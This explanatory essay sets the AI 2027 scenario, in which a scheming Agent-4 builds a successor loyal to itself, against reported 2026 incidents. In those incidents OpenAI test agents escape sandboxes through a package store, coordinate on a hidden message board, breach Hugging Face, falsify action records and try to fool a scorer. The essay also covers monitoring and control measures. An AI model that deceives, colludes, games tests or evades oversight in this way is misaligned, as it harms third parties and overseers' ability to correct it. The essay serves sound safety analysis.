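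None of this evidence proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes give false alarms, and the deliberately misaligned models show only that real misalignment could go unnoticed. Agent-4 behaves well in tests because it can recognise them, as they are shorter and simpler than its real work. Some staff argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would not catch the scheming.

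The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. But DeepCent, which was six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, is now only two months behind, partly because of the stolen weights. With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so in a two-month pause it would forgo about eight years of progress at the old rate and lose its lead.

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would hand the lead to China, unless the United States bombed Chinese data centres or quickly negotiated a treaty. The chief executive proposes extra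 safety training and better monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over its rivals allows. But unlike Fudenberg and Koh's leader, OpenBrain can shut down its current system and go back to an older one.

### The company races on

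OpenBrain edits the Spec and does some retraining, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying fault. Agent-4 continues designing Agent-5. Most of this work happens in the open, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research on making it follow the Spec. OpenBrain has about ten people with the expertise to object. In November 2027, after some debate, it deploys Agent-5 internally. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and nobody wants to pay more for a worse system, so most of the monitoring falls to Agent-2, which is no match for it.

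People then hand control to Agent-5. It produces convincing evidence that it is safe, including a fake tool for reading its thoughts, and the committee gives it more autonomy. Officials come to rely on its advice. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President declines because America is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues place people's last plausible chance to regain control in December 2027.

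DeepCent's system is also misaligned. The two systems reach an understanding, and each persuades its own government to build weapons and robot factories against the other. In 2029 they negotiate a peace that replaces them both with a single new system, which secretly serves the two of them. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

In this ending, the leader, OpenBrain, loses control first, though only by a few months. Agent-5 also inherits OpenBrain's computers and research, along with the trust of the American government. But it does not get a decisive strategic advantage, since it would rather bargain with DeepCent's system than fight it.

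### The company slows down

In the other ending, the committee cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate copies of Agent-4 saved at different dates and ask each the same questions about its work. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inside of a neural network and had hidden this so that it could use the knowledge on Agent-5. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down on this evidence.

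OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English, and deliberately does not train it to make its reasoning look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but staff can see any plotting in its reasoning. It is also slower, with a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. The researchers train many versions, read each one's reasoning to find what goes wrong, and change the training until they produce Safer-2, an aligned system, in January 2028.

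OpenBrain loses its lead as a result of all this. It recovers only because the President uses emergency powers to take over the AI projects of five trailing American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has about 10%. Its staff suspect that their own system has the same fault as Agent-4, but they are afraid to slow down and have less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had. They choose a quick fix that everyone in the room thinks is sound, and it fails. In July 2028 their system makes a secret deal with OpenBrain's system to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

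The follower therefore permanently loses control here, after the leader nearly does. DeepCent's system is misaligned in both endings, and the committee's decision determines whether the leader's is too. This fits the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard gambles.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the course that OpenBrain takes in this ending. In a note quoted in *AI 202X*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they write that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. Even with those assumptions, people cannot follow the research by the time of Safer-4, and AI systems have written most of the case for Safer-4's safety, so if the researchers made a mistake earlier, they will not find out in time.

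### What the story depends on

Automated research is the most important factor in the plot of AI 2027. Because of it, the systems produce work faster than the staff can check it, and Agent-4 ends up in charge of designing Agent-5. It also makes a two-month pause an enormous sacrifice, since the company would give up far more progress than if people were still doing the research.

In the scenario, the misalignment stays hidden largely because the AI reasons in neuralese, which humans can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, staff will notice misalignment much more easily and the outlook will be better. OpenBrain keeps readable reasoning until March 2027, so events up to December 2026 cannot settle this part of the forecast.

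In AI 2027, OpenBrain notices the trouble before anyone else and with its own tools, as the opposing view predicts, but those tools are good enough only to raise a suspicion. OpenBrain gets proof only after it has slowed down and looked harder. This ambiguous early evidence counts against the opposing view, because a leader that insists on proof before it gives up any of its lead will not get that proof.

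The executives' best argument at the committee is OpenBrain's short lead over DeepCent. Much of DeepCent's progress comes from theft, so better security in early 2027 would have given OpenBrain more time to be careful later.

A story with this many steps is unlikely to come true in every detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The general argument can still hold if several details are wrong. For instance, it needs a rival that is close behind, but not necessarily a Chinese one.

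### Objections to the dates

In the story, AI outperforms the best human coders in March 2027 and the best AI researchers in August, and becomes superintelligent in December. The March date relies on METR's measure of the longest task an AI system can usually complete. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed the doubling would keep getting faster, until systems could do tasks that take a person years.

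Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. He estimated that task length was doubling about every 135 days. At that rate, it would grow about 42-fold in two years, from one hour to a working week, which is still far short of years. The March 2027 date therefore depends on further acceleration.

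Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data in July, they raised the figure to about 75%.

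Their forecasts moved back and forth. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, a system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029. News articles that January discussed how the forecasts had changed, and the forecasters published a correction. Longterm Wiki summarises the correction as showing gradual shifts, not dramatic ones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 by April. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that it was November 2027 by August. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would not arrive before 2070.

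The August update relied less on task length, because the authors now saw huge weaknesses in that method. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up and guessed that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold one. If the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, it grows from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The starting point is very uncertain. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported a fourfold speed-up on average, while a METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low.

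In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) became much more confident that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, a level the AI 2027 scenario reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup so soon. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also write that companies are not on track to align such a system, and call for an industry-wide pause.

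The new forecast relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate would not surprise it. At 1.3 times, the factor due to AI would be only about 1.2. The forecasts have moved by a year or more within twelve months, so their exact dates should not carry much weight. They have moved in both directions as evidence came in, and the evidence of late 2026 has moved them back towards the original story.

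### Whether research can speed itself up

AI research needs both ideas and the computing power to test them. Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed for this from the start. OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed, yet they raise the research multiplier only to 4. Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect diminishing returns. If ordinary research would run out of improvements after five to ten years, a multiplier of 100 reaches that limit in 18 to 37 days and then stops helping. Their August 2026 model added the time it takes to train a new system on each improvement, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

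Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise a different doubt, about AI's ability to do open-ended research. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But most tests of that possibility use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve, and the result may not hold for later agents. If the gap persists, a real OpenBrain would stall at Agent-3, which codes superbly but has poor research judgement. In the story, OpenBrain trains that weakness away within months.

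Kapoor and colleagues argue more broadly that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. On this view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

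The objection that institutions adopt AI slowly counts mainly against the later part of *AI 2027*, in which the misaligned system inherits the company's lead. It counts much less against the earlier part, in which Agent-4 becomes misaligned and builds a successor loyal to it, Agent-5, within about two months. That happens inside one company and requires no change in outside institutions, so slow adoption would not prevent the company from losing control. Agent-5, however, needs officials, generals and factory owners to hand over their work within months. If they took years, people would have years to notice something wrong and switch it off.

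### Late 2026 in the story and in fact

Some things have happened earlier than in AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team first worries in January 2027 about a system that could break into outside servers. An unreleased OpenAI model had already breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach matches only part of what the team fears, since Agent-2 might also copy itself and survive undetected. As in the scenario, the leading companies have internal models well ahead of those they sell.

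In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is clearly ahead of its American rivals, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to rank at the end of 2026. A second scenario from the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adjusts for this by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain could simply shut down Agent-4. Both changes make the hopeful ending harder to reach, since a company with a one-month lead has less time to look for proof of misalignment, and its system may resist when the company finds some.

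The companies have also been more open than OpenBrain. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of tests, and senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI called for restraint. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders do nothing like this before the public learns about the warning signs from a leaked memo. The committee's choice might be easier if OpenBrain's rivals had already agreed to slow down, but AI 2027 has no ending in which that happens.

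## OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

In *AI 2027*, the leading company's own tools give the first warning about its most capable system. OpenAI, by contrast, learned that agents it was testing had broken into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had stopped and announced the break-in. The break-in took place in July 2026, more than six weeks after an OpenAI team had seen agents misbehaving in a similar way.

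### From a note to a break-in

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Copies of these models worked as agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and for many tasks they were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board that OpenAI had not set up. By 26 May agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet.

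Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found other cases of agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a run of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a given flaw to break into software. They found that the agents were passing messages through Artifactory, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

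On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders discovered the administrator access the next day, removed it and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. They fixed a software flaw and let testing resume.

Within about a day of the restart, agents were online again and had built a new board. Much like skilled human intruders, they found unknown flaws, used login details that other people had left exposed, and shared each discovery. By 13 July they had run their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

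| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees the message board in use and unauthorised internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and leave the test running | 46 |
| 4 July | The agents' traffic causes an outage | 53 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 56 |
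| 10 July | Agents find working login details for Hugging Face accounts | 59 |
| 11–13 July | Agents take over Hugging Face servers | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 65 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 70 |

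### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own before it knew whose agent it was. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that by the time the two companies' teams connected, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun reconstructing it with open-source models. So a company that is not among the leading developers, using models anyone can download, noticed the attack before the company whose agents carried it out.

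OpenAI did not suspect its own agents when it read the announcement, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the cause came two days later. The agents had turned to OpenAI's own research network, and a security tool flagged unusual use of accounts there. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI learned what had happened partly because the agents attacked it too, and partly because Hugging Face had kept good records.

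Staff were also slower than the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

This case only partly supports the view that a leading developer is well placed to notice trouble. OpenAI saw the first signs about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced anything, and nobody outside the company could have seen them. But the people who handled the July outage did not have the same information as the team that saw those signs in May, and the staff on call in June judged the activity harmless enough to let it continue. OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how much this mattered. The technical report says some early signals "could have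 triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

Outside pressure may have influenced how much OpenAI eventually published. By 24 July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that AI executives wanted more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asks OpenAI in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* to release details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI first described the May message board in a talk at a security conference on 5 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

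OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after its own alert, which compares well with the fictional OpenBrain, whose warning signs come out through a leaked memo. However, Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would have disclosed an incident that no outsider had noticed.

### An unreleased model with few safeguards

Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident together, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the model HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators estimate that IM1 ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell,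 ran the rest. IM1 is comparable in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it.

The second premise of the opening argument is that a leader uses its systems internally first, often with fewer safeguards. OpenAI did this in its July tests. The models it offers customers come with filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the option of a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI ran the tests without these because ExploitGym is supposed to measure what a model can do at full strength. A leader has to find out what its newest model can do before it knows what safeguards the model needs. During such tests, the sandbox has to contain the model with little help from other safeguards. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws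 in the package store that neither OpenAI nor the store's maker knew about.

OpenAI had less reason to leave out monitoring, because watching an agent's reasoning does not stop it from showing its full ability in a test. The company already had software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The software monitored many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests.

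This complicates the third premise, that nobody has tried the leader's methods on systems this capable. In July, OpenAI had a method that would probably have worked but was not using it where the danger was greatest. An oversight like this is easier to correct than a method that fails. But it also means a leader's expertise offers protection only if the company applies it everywhere its models run, including in experiments that only a few people know about.

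### Tasks with no known solution

OpenAI reviewed its records and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into with the specified flaw, though the creators did not intend this. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Unsolved tasks were therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as the others.

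IM1 rarely gave up. To measure its full ability, OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to probe their sandboxes and find the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large reasoning allowance had nothing useful left to do within the rules. OpenAI has since begun training its models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop.

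The agents had come to break rules more often during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test setup to get the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced IM1 and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on, as had the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data with each other. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work together using an approved tool.

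The timing matters for the fourth premise, that faults can pass from one system to the next. IM1 was in training during the weeks when agents could use the improvised board and reach the internet through the package store. When the team noticed this in late May, training may still have been reinforcing the behaviour in a model that OpenAI would test for hacking ability in July. If OpenAI had stopped the runs and closed the loophole in May, IM1 might have turned out differently.

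Another model could also exploit IM1's break-in without inheriting any fault from IM1 through training. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found material that IM1's agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this model had been through different late-stage training from Astra.

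### What OpenAI's later tests found

After the incident, OpenAI ran its improved monitoring software on the records of the agents' activity. It concluded that the software would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page would have come at least nine days before the alert on 19 July.

This is good evidence that the warning signs were visible, since the agents openly described what they were doing in their written reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the monitoring will catch the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve the software's detection of this type of behaviour, then tested it on the same incident. Someone also has to act on a warning. The June alert reached the right people, who connected it to the right test but let the test continue.

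OpenAI's new rules address that second problem more directly. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the people on call seem to have needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI also requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and testing where a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools, and is building a way to halt tests automatically if nobody responds.

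In another test, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that customers get. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the attack records OpenAI tested it on. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary.

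The 100-fold drop suggests that the same models are much safer in customers' hands than they were in the test, which supports the view that the danger is concentrated in internal use. It does not show how to make such tests safe, because they deliberately omit the customers' safeguards. The number of agents also matters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in July, and a single message from one agent started the main board. With that many attempts, even a rare behaviour can happen, and a board makes one agent's discovery available to all the others.

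METR and Redwood did not check either result, since the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside what they had agreed to study.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer for their test, ExploitGym, worked. OpenAI initially said, on 21 July, that its models had gone there to obtain the solutions, but METR found that the agents had already been able to produce the answers for days. To pass an ExploitGym task, a model has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it,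 because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got it. Most of what followed was an effort to fool that check.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags on the first evening and received a perfect score, so the attack did not improve their results.

The investigators also describe a good deal of organisation among the agents. One agent with a large allowance gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents recruited others that were near the end of their allowance to try experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks but would produce information for everyone else. The agents developed rules for claiming shared equipment and vetoing each other's plans, and toward the end some signed their messages cryptographically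 because agents had been mistaken for one another. But cooperation often broke down. Agents ignored requests to wait, overwrote each other's work, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

Remarks in the agents' reasoning show they knew that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". When another agent posted "GO" on the board, the first treated this as permission and carried on. A few agents refused throughout, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

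OpenAI lists this readiness to adopt goals from other agents among the causes of the incident. A leading developer that tests agents one at a time can miss the problem, because an agent that would have stopped when working alone may continue if enough others tell it to.

Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. At least 20% of those in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in this, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale, making it look as though they had run a different command. METR found that the agents were trying to mislead the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the joint report of the same title, that agents seemed only rarely motivated to deceive people. He cites a malicious code change with a misleading description as representative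 of the worst cases.

This is partly reassuring about the agents' motives, but less so about their abilities. The agents did not alter their written reasoning, which OpenAI's new monitoring relies on. In *AI 2027*, the leading company loses this source of evidence when its agents stop reasoning in English. A company that relied only on records of its agents' actions would already have had to worry about whether those records were accurate.

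### How independent the investigation was

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked with a selected set of about 285 agents' records, and for the third OpenAI shared a much larger set. They reviewed about 1,300 records in all, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

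The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, why, and how they worked together. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onward. That period excluded the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. The investigators could not run IM1, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers. The agreement also did not allow them to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

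OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. In a footnote, METR adds that the investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

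Another weakness was that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading, because many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments. They found that it was often biased toward the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it did not point out that an agent's action was plainly malicious. They saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

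Critics have argued that the report should not count as independent because three people had too little time, OpenAI decided what they could look at and publish, and their access to the next incident depends on the company's goodwill. Some want governments to require serious incidents to go to an investigator with the powers of the US agency that examines air crashes. METR responds in part that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared more than it had first agreed to, and set "an excellent precedent". But METR got less access than it thinks a proper investigation needs. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to search training data for similar incidents, and that a more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see what changes.

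The figures for agents and messages are probably sound. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But the public has only OpenAI's account of whether the fault came from training, whether it was widespread, and whether the safeguards now work, and these questions would decide whether leading developers lose control first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR does describe them, reporting that they told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

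### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many news reports described OpenAI's models as going rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word in comments that Common Dreams quoted in July. She argued that "rogue" and "loss of human control" lead people to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". In her view, the models were doing a hacking test, and OpenAI had given them hacking tools and a badly designed incentive.

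Much of the later evidence supports her. The agents were trying to get a good score, OpenAI had rewarded similar cheating in training, and many of their tasks had no honest solution. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the agents had a plan of their own from the start. Calling them rogue can also distract from people's decisions, such as leaving the monitors off and continuing the run in June.

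The agents did more than pursue their assigned task. Their instructions ruled out other methods, and their reasoning shows that they knew Hugging Face was off limits. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, which a system that cared only about its own score would not do. Others no longer mentioned the original task in their reasoning and were gathering access and login details because these might be useful to the group. Agent-3's subgoals turn into goals in a similar way in *AI 2027*.

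Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, accepts Khlaaf's explanation but draws the opposite lesson. He says the model was trying to do well on an exam and that the "AI itself was the attacker." Researchers expect faulty incentives to be one of the main causes of misalignment, so tracing the attack to one does not rule out misalignment. By the definition in the opening section, the agents were misaligned because they took actions that their developer did not intend.

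It is less clear whether OpenAI lost control of the agents. People could not reliably direct them. Hugging Face locked them out of its systems on 13 July, but they were running at OpenAI. For twelve days after testing resumed, nobody there who could have shut them down knew what they were doing. Once OpenAI's staff did know, they shut the tests down within about a day, and there is no sign that the agents resisted. OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on IM1's family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. On Apollo Research's scale, the event is a deviation, well short of bounded loss of control, because the known damage was small and people could end it easily. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Since then, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests.

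The damage stayed small partly because the agents' aims were narrow. On 19 July they had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, which is roughly where a misaligned system would have to start if it were trying to take over the company's lead. The agents used that access to work on their test, and at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before OpenAI's staff began to shut the runs down, agents solved one of the assigned hacking challenges.

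## OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026

The Hugging Face breach shows how long a leading developer can take to notice trouble. After OpenAI noticed the breach, it twice stopped some of its most important training between late July and the start of October 2026. It stopped the second time because an agent had reached the internet despite the controls that OpenAI added after the breach.

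### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, sets two thresholds for models in areas such as hacking. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release.

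A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had crossed this threshold. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in hacking and coding. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

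The July breach suggests that a High model can be dangerous before release, because Sol took part in it with a rating of only High. The framework's design implies that such a model is dangerous mainly after release, so OpenAI's policy was least demanding inside the company at the level where the harm occurred. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

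OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provided outside evidence for the rating on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute tested the models on a hardened, simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both took over the network unaided in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

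A developer can thus go from a model that always fails at something dangerous to one that always succeeds, as the first premise of the opening argument requires. The underlying skill may have risen more smoothly. Taking over a network involves many steps, and one failure can end the attempt. If an attack has 30 steps and the model must get every one right, a model with a 90% chance at each step completes the attack about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30). At 99% a step it succeeds about 74% of the time, and at 99.9% about 97%. Testers who record only whether the model finished would see success jump from rare to nearly certain, and would get more warning if they recorded each step. How much a new ability surprises the leading developer therefore depends partly on what that developer measures.

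OpenAI's own tests warned it nearly four months before the institute published its result, which fits the opposing view that a leader learns of dangers early. But the company had already been exposed on 19 July, 19 days before the announcement, when agents running on a model from the Astra family regained administrator access to part of its systems.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several halts of different sizes. As soon as OpenAI understood the Hugging Face breach, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

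OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff ran smaller ones to test the models' behavior and the safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra were also on hold, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

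Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates the two-week pause to late July. If so, it began before the Astra finding, and the breach must have been the main reason. OpenAI told the public only after the pause was over, which weakens it as a signal to competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back because it can see its rival holding back, so a rival that hears of a pause after it has ended cannot respond by pausing too.

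OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that "the point is not to stop progress", and presented the measures as a way to keep its ability to understand, align and secure its models ahead of what they can do.

Much of the engineering went into monitoring, which had not covered the July tests. The new system works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that it produces next.
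2. If a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to larger automated investigators, which use more computing power. They look through the agent's actions, its readable reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to the system's attention.
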